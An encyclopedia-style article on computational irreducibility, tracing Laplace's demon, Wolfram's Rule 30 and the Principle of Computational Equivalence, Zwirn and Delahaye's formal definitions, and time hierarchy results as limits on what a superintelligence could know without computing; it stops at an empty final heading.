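# Computational irreducibility and what a superintelligence could know without computing

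## Knowing the rules and knowing their consequences

A process is computationally irreducible if no method finds its later states with substantially less work than running it step by step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram popularized the idea in the 1980s, and it has since spread from the study of simple programs to philosophy and arguments about artificial intelligence. It matters there because knowing how a thing works is different from knowing what it will do. The rules of chess fit on a page and, together with the opening position, determine whether White can force a win, but nobody has been able to work out the answer. If some processes have no shortcut around such work, even a superintelligence (a mind that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every cognitive task but remains subject to logic and physics) would have to do that work to learn the result.

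In an 1814 essay, translated into English as *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows, at one instant, all the forces of nature and the situation of everything in it. For this intelligence, now known as Laplace's demon, "nothing would be uncertain", and the future would be as plain as the past. In the same sentence, Laplace also required the intelligence to be "sufficiently vast to submit these data to analysis". The laws and positions determine the future, but the intelligence still has to calculate it.

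Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet, and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Astronomers already had the law of gravity and records of the comet's earlier passages, and a more precise date followed from these. But to find that date, Alexis Clairaut had to work out how Jupiter and Saturn had disturbed the comet's path. Laplace reports that Clairaut placed its closest approach to the sun near the beginning of April 1759 "after immense calculations".

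Longley (2006), in *On the calculating power of Laplace's demon (Part I)*, distinguishes the claim that only one thing can happen from the claim that there is some way to know what will happen. Determinism is only the first claim, and it can hold without the second. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, credit the demon with the true starting state, the true law of change, and what they call computational omniscience, the ability to calculate the state at any later time arbitrarily fast. Their paper is about predictors who lack the exact law or the exact starting state, so they give the demon two imaginary apprentices with those defects and let both compute without limit. Computational irreducibility concerns an apprentice they leave out, who has the right law and the exact starting state but needs time for every step of the calculation.

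A blog post by a machine-learning researcher, *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), makes much the same division into laws, data and computing, and links the computing to Wolfram's idea. Its author points out that the demon was never Laplace's main concern. Within two pages Laplace turns to human ignorance, which is why he needs a theory of probability. The author also asks whether a proof that one of the three ingredients is irreducible would show that a demon-like intelligence is impossible, and admits to not knowing.

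### Superintelligence and omniscience

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. This definition compares the intellect with people and doesn't imply that it knows everything, or even most things. Superintelligence is therefore a much more modest notion than omniscience, which means knowing every truth, however hard it would be to discover.

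People nevertheless tend to conflate the two notions. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) trace this partly to Laplace. If the world were as predictable as he thought, a sufficiently intelligent agent should be able to excel at anything. They argue that it could not, even with arbitrarily large amounts of computing power and memory, as long as the laws of physics still applied to it. Their main reason is chaos, the exponential growth of small differences in the starting state, which ruins predictions based on imprecise measurements. This argument doesn't depend on how much computation a prediction requires. Computational irreducibility does, so their definition of superintelligence is poorly suited to testing it, because it allows the agent as much computation as it likes.

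A LessWrong commenter on *superintelligence is not omniscience*, a copy of the same essay, objected that it merges the claim that there is little room above human ability with the claim that a superintelligence would not know everything. The commenter accepted the second claim but denied the first, giving the example of an AI that can do whatever ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people could do together, each running at a hundred times human speed. Such an AI would fall well short of omniscience but still far exceed humanity's abilities. The objection is sound, because a proof that no possible mind could know some fact does not show how far a superintelligence could surpass humans.

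Omniscience may also be impossible for reasons other than limited computing power. Scientific American describes a proof by David Wolpert that no device inside a universe can determine every quantity in that universe, however much computing power it has.

### Three reasons for not knowing

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, separate three sources of unpredictability, and they call for different remedies.

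Sometimes information is missing. If nobody has measured the position of a particular air molecule, no amount of reasoning about the laws of motion will supply it, even if the molecule's path is as regular as a planet's, as Laplace held. One of the apprentices in the paper by Frigg and colleagues also lacks information. She knows the exact law by which the fish in a pond multiply and can compute without limit, but she can offer only probabilities because her measurement of the starting population is slightly off.

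Sometimes no general method exists for working out the consequences of known rules. The standard example is that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. This is true even when the program's full text is available.

Sometimes a method exists but takes too much computation to carry out. The definition of pi fixes the digit in decimal place 10³⁰ (a 1 followed by thirty zeros), and known methods would produce it given enough time. Laplace wrote that in mathematics "the most distant consequences participate in the certainty of the principle", and in that sense this digit is as certain as the 3 at the front, but nobody can say what it is.

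These cases differ in how much unlimited computing would help. It would produce the digit of pi at once but would not help with the unmeasured molecule. It would help partly with programs, because running a program long enough shows that it stops if it ever does, but a program that is still running could still stop later.

Real predictors usually face several of these problems at once. Vastola (2020), in *Can Brazilian butterfly flaps destroy the universe?*, finds that a physical demon would lose much of its power to quantum mechanics, chaos, incompleteness (the existence of statements that a given formal system can neither prove nor refute) and physical limits on computation. Quantum mechanics and chaos mainly deprive the demon of information, and incompleteness is a failure of method. Only the limits on computation concern how much computation a prediction takes, which is also the problem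 that computational irreducibility raises.

### What a shortcut saves

Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time takes 999,999 additions. A faster method pairs the smallest number with the largest, the second smallest with the second largest, and so on. Each pair adds up to 1,000,001 and there are 500,000 pairs, so the total is 500,000,500,000. The same reasoning gives the formula n(n+1)/2 for any n, which takes one addition, one multiplication and one halving. When n is a trillion, the slow method takes almost a trillion additions, while the formula takes the same three operations on somewhat longer numbers.

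The formula is a shortcut, a method that gives the result of a process with substantially less work than running it. Someone who had seen only the slow method might think the million additions were necessary. Failure to find a shortcut is some evidence that none exists, but not very strong evidence.

To compare how much computation different tasks take, mathematicians count steps on a Turing machine. Alan Turing introduced this model of a computer in a 1936 paper, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* describes it. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head positioned over one cell at a time. In a single step, the head reads the symbol, keeps or replaces it, moves one cell left or right, and enters its next internal state. A finite program determines what the head does for every combination of symbol and state. When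 the machine reaches its halting state, the tape holds the result.

A Turing machine is an impractical design for a computer, but it matters because, according to the Church–Turing thesis, it can compute whatever any other reasonable and general kind of computer can. Any argument from the limits of Turing machines to the limits of a superintelligence depends on this thesis, which is not a theorem.

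How fast the number of steps grows with n, the size of the question, usually matters most. A method runs in O(n) steps if the number of steps grows at most in proportion to n, and in O(n²) steps if it grows at most in proportion to n². Formally, f(n) is O(g(n)) if there are constants c and n₀ such that |f(n)| ≤ c|g(n)| for every n above n₀. A method that takes 3n + 50 steps is thus O(n). Doubling n doubles work proportional to n and quadruples work proportional to n².

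The notation deliberately ignores constant factors. A faster chip speeds up every method by some constant factor, and Zwirn and Delahaye cite a theorem that redesigning the Turing machine can do nearly the same. Changing the type of machine can make a larger difference. To check whether a string of n letters reads the same backwards, a machine with one tape needs on the order of n² steps, because its head must keep travelling between the two ends, while a machine with two tapes needs only on the order of n. The definition of irreducibility therefore includes the word "substantially" to exclude savings by a constant factor, and anyone making a finer comparison must first specify the type of machine.

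Much of the argument about irreducibility uses cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells. At every step, one fixed rule gives each cell a new state based on its current state and those of its neighbours. In the simplest family, the cells form a row, each holds a 0 or a 1, and the rule uses only the states of a cell and the two cells beside it. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, each identified by a number.

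Rule 158, for example, turns a cell into 0 if the three cells read 000, 101 or 110, and into 1 otherwise. From a single 1 in a row of 0s, it produces 111, then 11101, then 1110011, then 111011101. Each row is two cells wider than the last, so computing the first thousand steps takes about a million updates of single cells. But Zwirn and Delahaye note that the rows follow a simple pattern. Row 1,000 is 1110 repeated five hundred times, followed by a 1, so it can be written down directly in 2,001 symbols. Using the pattern reduces the work for row n from O(n²) to O(n). They could see no comparable pattern for Rule 30, another member of the family.

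### One answer and a method for every answer

A single fact is never irreducible by itself. The formula for the sum up to 1,000,000 is quick, but a program that just prints 500,000,500,000 is quicker. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that for any finite piece of data, the fastest program is one that just prints it. This is true even of the digit of pi in place 10³⁰. Of the ten programs that each print a single digit from 0 to 9, one is correct and finishes in an instant. Nobody knows which, and the whole difficulty is finding out. But a definition based only on whether a fast program exists would count every single fact as easy to compute. The same goes for a thousand facts, or a million, because a program can print them from a table.

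The remedy is to require one method that takes n as its input and answers correctly for every n, which no finite table can do. Complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much time and memory computations need, defines its problems the same way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the problem PRIMES is to decide whether any given natural number is prime, and whether 91 is prime is only one instance of it. Zwirn and Delahaye likewise require a single machine that computes every state of the automaton. They considered definitions that measure how hard each state is to produce by itself, but rejected them because some processes only ever return a 0 or a 1, and it makes no sense to call a single 0 hard to produce.

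Calling a particular fact irreducible is shorthand for saying that it is one answer in an endless series, and that no general method for the series does substantially better than running the process.

People learn most facts that are hard to compute by looking them up or being told. A reader who found Clairaut's date for the comet in print learned it in seconds, because Clairaut had already done the calculation. People can also learn the outcome of a physical event by waiting for it. An astronomer who couldn't do the calculation could have watched the sky until the comet returned, but by then a prediction would have been useless.

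Answers learned from others can become less reliable as they are passed along. Laplace imagined a report that passes through twenty witnesses in turn, each reliable nine times out of ten, and calculated that the probability that the final report is true is less than one in eight. A superintelligence with a vast memory and good records would avoid much of this problem, and could immediately look up many answers that people and other machines had already worked out. But it could not learn an answer this way if nobody had worked it out yet.

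Are there facts that no mind can know until someone or something has run the computation? If so, how much would that limit a superintelligence?

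## Wolfram's case that complex processes have no shortcut

Wolfram thinks the world is full of such facts. In the early 1980s he experimented with simple cellular automata, many of which produced patterns far more complicated than their rules. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he recalls that these experiments convinced him that undecidability, the lack of any general method for answering a question, was vastly more common than people had assumed.

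In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) starts from the idea that a physical theory describes a computation that turns starting data into later states, and that a computer is itself a physical system. Much of theoretical physics consists of finding shorter computations that reach the same result. Wolfram argues that such a shortcut works when its computation is more sophisticated than any the system itself can perform. But some physical systems are universal, meaning they can carry out any computation given the right starting state. If no physical system is more sophisticated than a universal one, there is no shortcut to predicting what a universal system does, and people can find out only by simulating or watching it.

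Wolfram assumes that matter holds a finite density of information and transmits it at a finite rate through a space with finitely many dimensions. He expects that a universal computer could then simulate any physical system.

Wolfram admits that the known ways of building universal computers out of colliding spheres or chemical reactions are arcane. If irreducible processes occurred only in such systems, they would be rare. He argues that they are common, citing as evidence that scientists study many systems only by simulation and know few shortcuts for them. This evidence reflects only what scientists have found so far, and Wolfram hedges his claims accordingly, calling four of the seven automaton patterns in the paper "probably" irreducible.

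### Two rules and one black cell

Under Rule 90, a cell turns black (1) if exactly one of its two neighbours was black, and white (0) otherwise. Logicians call this operation XOR, so the rule is "left XOR right". Rule 30 is "left XOR (centre OR right)", where OR gives 1 if at least one of its two cells is 1. From a single black cell, the two rules produce these rows:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
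|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |
| 5 | 10100000101 | 11011110111 |

Every second cell in a Rule 90 row is white. Each of the other cells depends on the two cells diagonally above it, just as each number in Pascal's triangle is the sum of the two above it. If these other cells are numbered from 0 at the left edge, cell k in row t is black exactly when number k in row t of Pascal's triangle, also counted from 0, is odd.

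A theorem of Lucas makes this easy to check without building the triangle. With t and k written in binary, the cell is black exactly when every 1 in k has a 1 in the same position in t. For t = 10 (1010) and k = 2 (0010), the single 1 in k has a match, so the cell is black, and the number in Pascal's triangle is odd (45). For k = 3 (0011), the last 1 has no match, so the cell is white, and the number is even (120). *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) uses the same theorem to study related automata.

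The test works because equal values cancel under XOR. After two steps of Rule 90, a cell holds the XOR of the cells two away on each side, because its own old value enters twice and cancels. Likewise, four steps combine the cells four away on each side, and eight steps combine the cells eight away. Ten steps are therefore a jump of eight followed by a jump of two. The first jump turns the single black cell into two, eight cells either side of the centre. The second turns those into four, six and ten cells from the centre on each side, which are places 0, 2, 8 and 10 in the row. For row 1,000,000, comparing 20 binary digits replaces about a trillion single-cell updates.

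Nobody knows a comparable jump for Rule 30. If p, q and r are the states of the left, centre and right cells, the centre cell's new state is the remainder when p + q + r + qr is divided by 2. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) remarks that without the product qr this would be Rule 150, for which ordinary algebra gives a complete theory. The product stops pairs of terms from cancelling. When he composes the rule with itself repeatedly, the expressions keep getting longer, with no apparent simplification.

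### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

The 1985 argument applies most directly to universal systems. To extend it to most of nature, Wolfram needs a broader claim, which he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence (*A New Kind of Science*, chapter 12). It holds that almost every process that isn't obviously simple carries out computations of equivalent sophistication. On this view, Rule 30, the weather and the human brain all pass a low threshold, beyond which no process is more sophisticated than another.

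Wolfram reasons that because Rule 30's pattern isn't obviously simple, Rule 30 is as sophisticated as any other system, including a scientist's brain or computer. The brain or computer would have to be more sophisticated than Rule 30 to predict it with much less work than running it takes. He concludes that neither can do this in general, which makes Rule 30 computationally irreducible.

Wolfram considers irreducibility a more genuine limit than the ones physicists usually cite. In a note to the same chapter, he suspects that the supposed limits from chaos and quantum measurement come from incomplete analysis, and he considers Gödel's incompleteness theorem much closer to irreducibility. Heninger and Johnson argue against omniscience mainly from chaos, a limit that Wolfram doubts.

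The principle is not a theorem, and "obviously simple" has no exact definition. The best evidence for it is that some very simple systems have turned out to be universal. Among the 256 simplest automata, Rule 110 and three close variants are universal. In 2007 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether one very small Turing machine is universal, and within about four months he had a proof that it is. These results show that a system can be universal with few parts, but not that nearly every complicated-looking process is universal, and nobody has proved this even for Rule 30. Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* lists Rule 30's universality as an open problem that seems much more difficult. The proof for Rule 110 builds a computer from recognisable structures in its patterns, and Rule 30 has no obvious structures of this kind.

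A complicated appearance doesn't rule out a shortcut either, as one of Wolfram's own examples shows. The successive powers of 3, written in base 6 one under another, form a complicated pattern of digits that a cellular automaton can generate row by row. But the last few digits of 3¹⁶ can be found without generating sixteen rows, by squaring 3 four times and dropping the higher digits each time. The structure of multiplication makes some of the pattern easy to predict. Wolfram knows of nothing similar for Rule 30, although he allows that someone may find it.

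Proving that a system is universal also doesn't prove that its behavior from a particular starting state is irreducible. No program can predict, well ahead of time, the output of every program on a universal machine, because someone could write a program that runs the predictor on itself and outputs the opposite. But that program is designed to defeat the predictor, and most starting states aren't designed at all. Rule 110 is universal, yet it predictably leaves an entirely white row white forever. Wolfram concedes in his 2019 post that universality guarantees that suitable starting states exist, but doesn't establish anything about a particular starting state or how long a particular result will take to compute. A proof that Rule 30 is universal would therefore leave open whether its growth from a single black cell has a shortcut.

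A proof that it isn't universal wouldn't show that it has a shortcut, either. Wolfram pointed out in 1985 that a system may be unable to perform some computations and still allow no shortcut through the ones it does perform.

Another gap in the argument is that even if the principle is true and no mind is more powerful in kind than Rule 30, it doesn't follow that no mind could be substantially faster. In the 1985 paper, Wolfram treats computers as comparable when the resources they need differ only by a polynomial, such as n². By that standard, the one-tape and two-tape machines that check whether a string reads the same backwards are comparable, yet on a string of a million letters the two-tape machine is roughly a million times faster.

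### The Rule 30 Prizes

In October 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 each for answers to three questions about Rule 30's centre column, the successive states of the original black cell. The column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, according to MathWorld's *Rule 30*.

Wolfram asks whether the centre column of Rule 30 ever settles into a repeating cycle. It doesn't within the first billion steps, but a cycle could still begin later. Wolfram found another automaton, with four colours, whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then stays at one value for at least a million more. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns of Rule 30 can both become periodic. Her proof uses the fact that the rule can also be run sideways. A cell, its right-hand neighbour and the cell below it together determine the state of its left-hand neighbour, so two adjacent columns determine everything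 to their left. If both columns repeated forever, that whole region would too, which is impossible for a pattern that starts from a single cell.

This leaves the possibility that one column repeats by itself. Condrey's September 2026 preprint, *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, ruled out the simplest case, in which a column eventually stays one colour. A centre cell that never changes forces the cells to its left, one after another, into a pattern with infinitely many black cells, but a pattern grown from a single cell has only finitely many in any row. The cases in which a column ends up alternating between black and white, or repeating a longer cycle, remain open.

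Another prize is for showing whether black and white occur equally often in the long run. After a billion steps, Wolfram counted 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones. The excess of 50,076 is unremarkable, since a billion tosses of a fair coin would typically leave an imbalance of tens of thousands. If a fair coin chose the colour of every starting cell, the centre cell would be equally likely to be black or white at each step, because flipping the leftmost starting cell that can affect it always flips its colour. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves a theorem to this effect, but notes that it does not apply to the pattern that starts from a single black cell.

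The remaining prize question, which bears directly on irreducibility, is whether finding the nth cell of the column takes at least on the order of n steps. Running the rule takes about n² cell updates, and Wolfram knows of no method whose work grows as a smaller power of n. He calls the choice of n as the threshold somewhat arbitrary. If the best possible method took about n steps, the answer would still be yes, even though that method would find the millionth cell with roughly a million times less work than running the rule. His symbolic version of the question is stricter than the one in words, because a yes would also require ruling out methods whose work is proportional to n.

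If the answer to this question is yes, then the column also never repeats, because a repeating column would take little computation. Wolfram strongly suspects that the answer is yes. But he warns that it is very hard to prove a lower bound, which is a minimum number of steps that any method must take to solve a problem, and that most known bounds are little more than the time needed to read the problem.

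Wolfram has no proof, but he has a long record of failed attempts to find regularities. He ran many statistical tests on the centre column of Rule 30 and never detected a significant departure from randomness. Such tests can miss structure that matters. *Insights Gained after a Decade of Cellular Automata-based Cryptography* (2024) describes how Meier and Staffelbach attacked a random-number generator that Wolfram had based on Rule 30. They exploited a regularity that is easy to see in the rule itself, the simple way it depends on one of the outer cells. Their attack does not provide a shortcut for computing the centre column.

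All three prizes appear to be unclaimed. MathWorld's entry, which cites a lecture from August 2026, describes the questions but mentions no solution, and Condrey states that his result does not settle the question about repetition.

### A search for shortcuts in small machines

In *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011) tried to measure how often small programs have shortcuts. They took all 2,985,984 Turing machines of one type with three internal states and two symbols, and ran each on the inputs 0 to 20 for up to 1,000 steps. When some of a machine's runs had not finished, they gave the results of the finished runs to a program that searches for a formula behind a sequence of whole numbers. They used the formula to predict the missing results, then ran the machine for longer to check the predictions. A prediction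 counted as correct only if it matched the output, running time and amount of tape used.

They focused on machines with some unfinished runs and at least one finished run of 480 steps or more. Removing duplicates left 1,684 machines. On the first attempt, the program made wrong predictions for 45 machines and missed results for another 108. With a better predictor and checks of up to two million steps, it failed on eight machines, or 0.47%. One of these took 894,481,409 steps to halt. In a sample of 30,955 four-state machines, the program failed on 69 in the first round. The paper prints this as a ".78 success rate", but the counts give 99.78%.

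Most of these small machines had shortcuts, and ordinary mathematical software could find them. This hardly damages Wolfram's principle, which exempts obviously simple processes, and Zenil and colleagues raise the possibility that all the three-state machines are too simple. But the result does show that a long calculation may look irreducible only because no one has searched for a formula. Even so, a formula found this way could be right for 21 inputs and wrong for the next.

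The eight failures are even weaker evidence, since they show only that one program found no formula. The output of one machine begins 21, 43, 1367, 2735, 1398111, 2796223. Every second number is twice the one before it plus 1, so the sequence has at least some order that the program couldn't use. The researchers also found that converting outputs from binary to decimal could hide a pattern. The digits in the strings 1, 10, 101 and 1010 alternate, but the program received the strings as 1, 2, 5 and 10. The researchers read Wolfram's claim as one about knowledge, that in general nobody knows a shortcut, and this kind of experiment can't support a stronger claim.

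### What a larger mind could gain

According to Wolfram's 1985 paper, no procedure that anyone could physically carry out would provide a shortcut through an irreducible process. That would apply to any superintelligence made of matter, whether it was an artificial mind or an enlarged brain. Faster hardware would let it get through the steps sooner, but it would still have to take them.

A superintelligence might still find many shortcuts that people have missed. At the end of the 1985 paper, Wolfram allows that simpler computations can answer some questions about irreducible systems. He calls the orderly parts of such systems pockets of reducibility. Rule 30 has several. In the table above, the runs of 1s at the right-hand end of each row have lengths 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, 3, and the next two rows end in runs of length 1 and 6. Rowland (2006), in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, proved that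 this sequence is nested. Every second length is 1, every second one of the rest is 3, every second one of those left is 4, and so on. The length in row t therefore depends only on how many times 2 divides t + 1. It is 1 whenever t is even, so for half of all rows a person can give the length immediately, however far down the row is.

The diagonals parallel to the edges of the pattern are also orderly, since each eventually repeats. But Nersissian proved that the repeating blocks grow longer without limit as one moves inward from either edge. This order therefore becomes less useful towards the centre, and it has not yielded a formula for the centre column.

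How much a superintelligence could gain depends on how many pockets remain to be found and how many of the questions people care about fall inside them. Wolfram's principle gives no estimate of either. In 2019 Wolfram reported that he had tried to find a neural network that could compute the centre column with less work, and had made no progress. That result is discouraging, but it tested only the neural networks of the time, on an exceptionally difficult sequence.

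More recent systems have done better on other processes. *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, describes a system that researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge built around the language model Gemini. The system looked for patterns in the runs of small Turing machines, proposed rules that cover many steps at once, and proved them with proofs that software could check. It found such rules for eleven six-state machines with no known earlier analysis. The rules let people skip long stretches of each machine's run, but they still don't know whether any of the eleven ever halts.

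## What complexity theory can prove

A search can show that a process has a shortcut by finding one, but repeated failures to find one don't show that none exists. Proving that requires a lower bound on the computation needed, and the bound has to hold for every possible method, including those nobody has thought of yet. Complexity theorists therefore treat irreducibility as something to prove for one process or problem at a time.

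### Defining "no other way"

Zwirn and Delahaye compared the time it takes to list every row of an automaton up to row n with the time it takes to find row n alone. Starting from one black cell and ignoring constant factors, the simplest automata fall into these groups:

| Examples | Listing rows 1 to n | Finding row n alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rules 0 and 4 | n | constant |
| Rule 2 | n | n |
| Rules 90 and 158 | n² | n |
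| Rules 30 and 110 | n² | unknown |

Rule 2 shows why irreducibility can't be defined by speed alone. The rule moves its single black cell one place sideways at each step, so row n is a 1 followed by n 0s. Writing that row takes about as long as running the rule, so no method is substantially faster, yet the rule's behavior is easy to predict. Zwirn and Delahaye don't want to call such a rule irreducible. They also want their definition to capture Wolfram's intuition that the only way to find row n is to compute all the earlier rows.

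This intuition is too strict if taken literally. Rule 135, started from a single white cell in a black row, produces the same pattern as Rule 30 with black and white swapped. A program could run Rule 135 for n steps, swap the colors at the end, and output row n of Rule 30 without writing any of Rule 30's earlier rows. This shouldn't count as a shortcut, because the program is still running Rule 30 with the colors swapped.

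The rows of Rule 30 look random, but a definition of irreducibility based on randomness can also admit trivial automata. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A thousand repetitions of 01 have low complexity, because a short program can print them, but fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten binary digits. Zwirn and Delahaye considered calling an automaton irreducible if the complexity of row n always exceeds that of the number n by some fixed amount. The trivial automata that pass this test include one that only adds a black cell to each end of a solid black row.

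Kolmogorov complexity doesn't single out Rule 30 either, because it measures the length of the shortest program that produces an output, and irreducibility is about how long the computation takes. The instruction "Run Rule 30 for a million steps from one black cell" completely describes a row of 2,000,001 cells, so the row has low Kolmogorov complexity however random it looks.

Charles Bennett's logical depth is roughly the time a universal machine needs to produce a string from its shortest program. A random string is shallow because its shortest program simply prints it, while a deep string contains order that only a long computation can produce. Zwirn and Delahaye considered requiring the depth of row n to grow like n², but depth is measured from each row's own shortest program, whereas irreducibility concerns a single program for all the rows.

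### Following nearly the same path

Zwirn and Delahaye's final definition starts from machines that list all the rows in order. Let T(n) be the time the fastest such machine takes to reach row n, so T(n)/n is its average time per row. For Rule 30, T(n) grows like n². Another machine approximates the listing if it writes down an intermediate result for each earlier row on its way to row n, and one fixed converter can turn each result into the corresponding row in much less time than T(n)/n. The process is irreducible if every machine that computes row n for all n approximates the listing.

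The time limit on the converter was too tight. A row of Rule 30 has 2n + 1 cells, so the converter needs about 2n steps just to write it, while the average time per row is only proportional to n. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, notes that no converter can exist for such automata if the limit is any tighter than this average. Rule 30 therefore could not qualify under the 2011 wording, whatever its behaviour. Zwirn revised the definition after Serge Grigorieff found a counterexample to the original. The new version allows the converter up to a constant multiple of the average time and lets the intermediate results differ from one n to another.

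With this definition, Zwirn can prove that no machine computes row n of an irreducible process more than a constant factor faster than the fastest machine that lists every row in order. Suppose a machine M computes row n for every n. Because the process is irreducible, M produces intermediate results that the converter can turn into the earlier rows. A second machine can run M, convert each intermediate result as it appears and write down the row. The conversions together take at most a constant multiple of M's own time, so the second machine takes at most a constant factor longer than M. Since the second machine lists every row in order, it can't be substantially faster than the fastest machine that does so, and therefore neither can M.

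The proof is short because the definition already contains most of the conclusion. To apply the theorem to Rule 30, someone would have to show that every possible machine for the task passes through something close to the earlier rows. That is harder than proving a lower bound on time, and it is more than is needed to rule out a shortcut. If every method takes as long as running the process, a mind can't get the answer any sooner, even if the methods go through different steps.

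### Candidates without proofs

In 2011 Zwirn and Delahaye left open whether any explicit function meets their definition. They suggested six candidates:

- 2ⁿ written in base 10
- n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n
- the nth prime number
- the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x), with a limited number of digits
- Rule 30
- Rule 110

Some functions on the list soon turned out not to belong there. Zwirn observed in 2013 that a machine can compute 3²ⁿ as 3ⁿ × 3ⁿ and so skip most of the earlier powers. The same method works for 2ⁿ. A machine can also multiply the numbers from 1 to n in any order, so it can find n! without computing the earlier factorials.

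He proposed new candidates, including a function that counts how many of the first n strings belong to a set whose membership a program can decide. In general, getting the count seems to require testing the strings one by one, though for some sets, such as the strings of even length, arithmetic alone is enough.

*Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) adds a function whose values are taken in order from the decimals of an irrational number. The first value is the first decimal, and each later value is the number formed by the next n decimals, where n is the previous value. For the square root of 2, which is 1.41421356..., the first two values are 4 and 1421. The third has 1,421 digits, and the fourth has too many digits to write down even with all the matter in the universe.

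Zwirn also mentions Langton's ant, an imaginary ant that turns left or right depending on the colour of its square and changes that colour before moving on. Starting on a grid of a single colour, it wanders for about 10,000 steps and then builds a straight road by repeating a pattern of 104 steps forever. Nobody could have guessed this from the rule. But once the road has begun, we can locate the ant a trillion steps later by dividing by 104, so its path from that starting grid is not irreducible. The ant might behave differently on other starting grids.

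In the same paper, Zwirn says it is an open problem whether any function is irreducible in his sense. He expects that minds with much greater powers of calculation would find the ant less surprising than people do. He argues that some processes would still surprise them as long as those powers were finite.

### The time hierarchy theorem

If the requirement about the path is dropped and only the cost counts, existence is no longer in doubt. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first time hierarchy theorem, which in outline says that more time lets machines solve more problems. In the version that Zwirn and Delahaye give, for every suitable time limit f(n) above n, some yes-or-no problem is solvable within f(n)g(n) steps but not within f(n) steps, provided that g(n) grows faster than log n. Some problems, for example, are solvable in O(n² log² n) steps but not in O(n²). (Logarithms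 here are to base 2, so log n is about 20 when n is a million.)

The proof constructs such a problem by building a machine, D, that disagrees with every fast program:

1. D receives the text of a program p, which is n symbols long.
2. D runs p on p's own text, and breaks off once D itself has taken n² log² n steps.
3. If p has answered yes by then, D answers no. Otherwise D answers yes.

Suppose a program q always gives the same answer as D but takes at most a constant multiple of n² steps. When D is given the text of q, it runs q on that text. Keeping track of the simulation multiplies the number of steps by about log n, so D can finish running q in roughly n² log n steps, well within its allowance when n is large. D then returns the opposite of q's answer, which contradicts the assumption that the two always agree.

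If q's text is too short for the allowance to cover the constant factors, its author can pad it with comments, which don't affect how it runs. For a text of a million symbols, the allowance is about 400 trillion steps, while n² is one trillion.

The argument depends only on q's running time, so q would be wrong even if a superintelligence had written it. This makes the theorem a much firmer limit than any record of failed searches.

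The result is also narrow. Nobody needs to know whether a program answers yes when run on its own text for a set time, and the problem exists only because D is designed to disagree with every fast program. The theorem also doesn't show that any single question is hard. A fast program might agree with D about almost every text that people would ever write, as long as it is wrong about at least one text.

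The argument also has a problem when machines may toss coins and occasionally err. D would have to imitate programs that answer yes half the time and no half the time, which would make its own answers unreliable, and no algorithm can tell in advance which programs behave this way. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) explains that researchers know a hierarchy theorem for these coin-tossing machines only in modified forms, one of which gives the machine an extra bit of advice.

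### Why a universal machine can't run much faster

The hierarchy theorem also limits how much universal machines can be sped up. A universal machine with two or more tapes can run any other machine's program with a slowdown of only about log n. Some problems can't be solved in n² steps but can be solved in slightly more than n² log n steps, so a universal machine can solve them in slightly more than n² log² n steps. If another machine gave all the same answers as the universal machine but was faster by slightly more than a factor of log² n, it would solve these problems in n² steps, which is impossible. Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that nobody can speed up a universal machine by substantially more than a factor of log² n, or about 400 for a question a million symbols long.

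This is the closest mathematics comes to Wolfram's claim that universal systems can't be predicted faster than they run. But it applies only to a method that must handle every program, not to a method for one program or one starting state.

Constant factors fall outside this limit. By the linear speed-up theorem, for any Turing machine that takes f(n) steps, there is an equivalent one that takes εf(n) + n, where ε can be as small as one likes. The new machine packs several symbols into one. If its tape alphabet has a separate symbol for each of the 1,024 strings of ten 0s and 1s, one step can replace several. The step count falls only because each step is a more complicated operation, and the machine needs a much larger program. Constant factors still matter to a person waiting for an answer, and theorems about growth rates don't determine whether a better mind would need an hour or a century.

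In 1967, Manuel Blum published a proof that some computable functions have no fastest program. For each program that computes such a function, there is another that is much faster on all large enough inputs, and so on without end. Computing such a function therefore has no definite minimum amount of work, so the claim that every computation has one is false as a general thesis.

Blum built these functions specially for his proof, and Zwirn reports a widespread belief that no natural problem behaves this way. Leonid Levin proved that many search problems have a program that is the fastest up to a constant factor. Zwirn restricts his definition to functions that have a fastest program, and argues that cellular automata meet this condition. His argument shows only that there is a fastest way to list all the rows. For Rule 30, nobody knows whether there is a fastest way to find row n alone.

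### Lower bounds for natural problems

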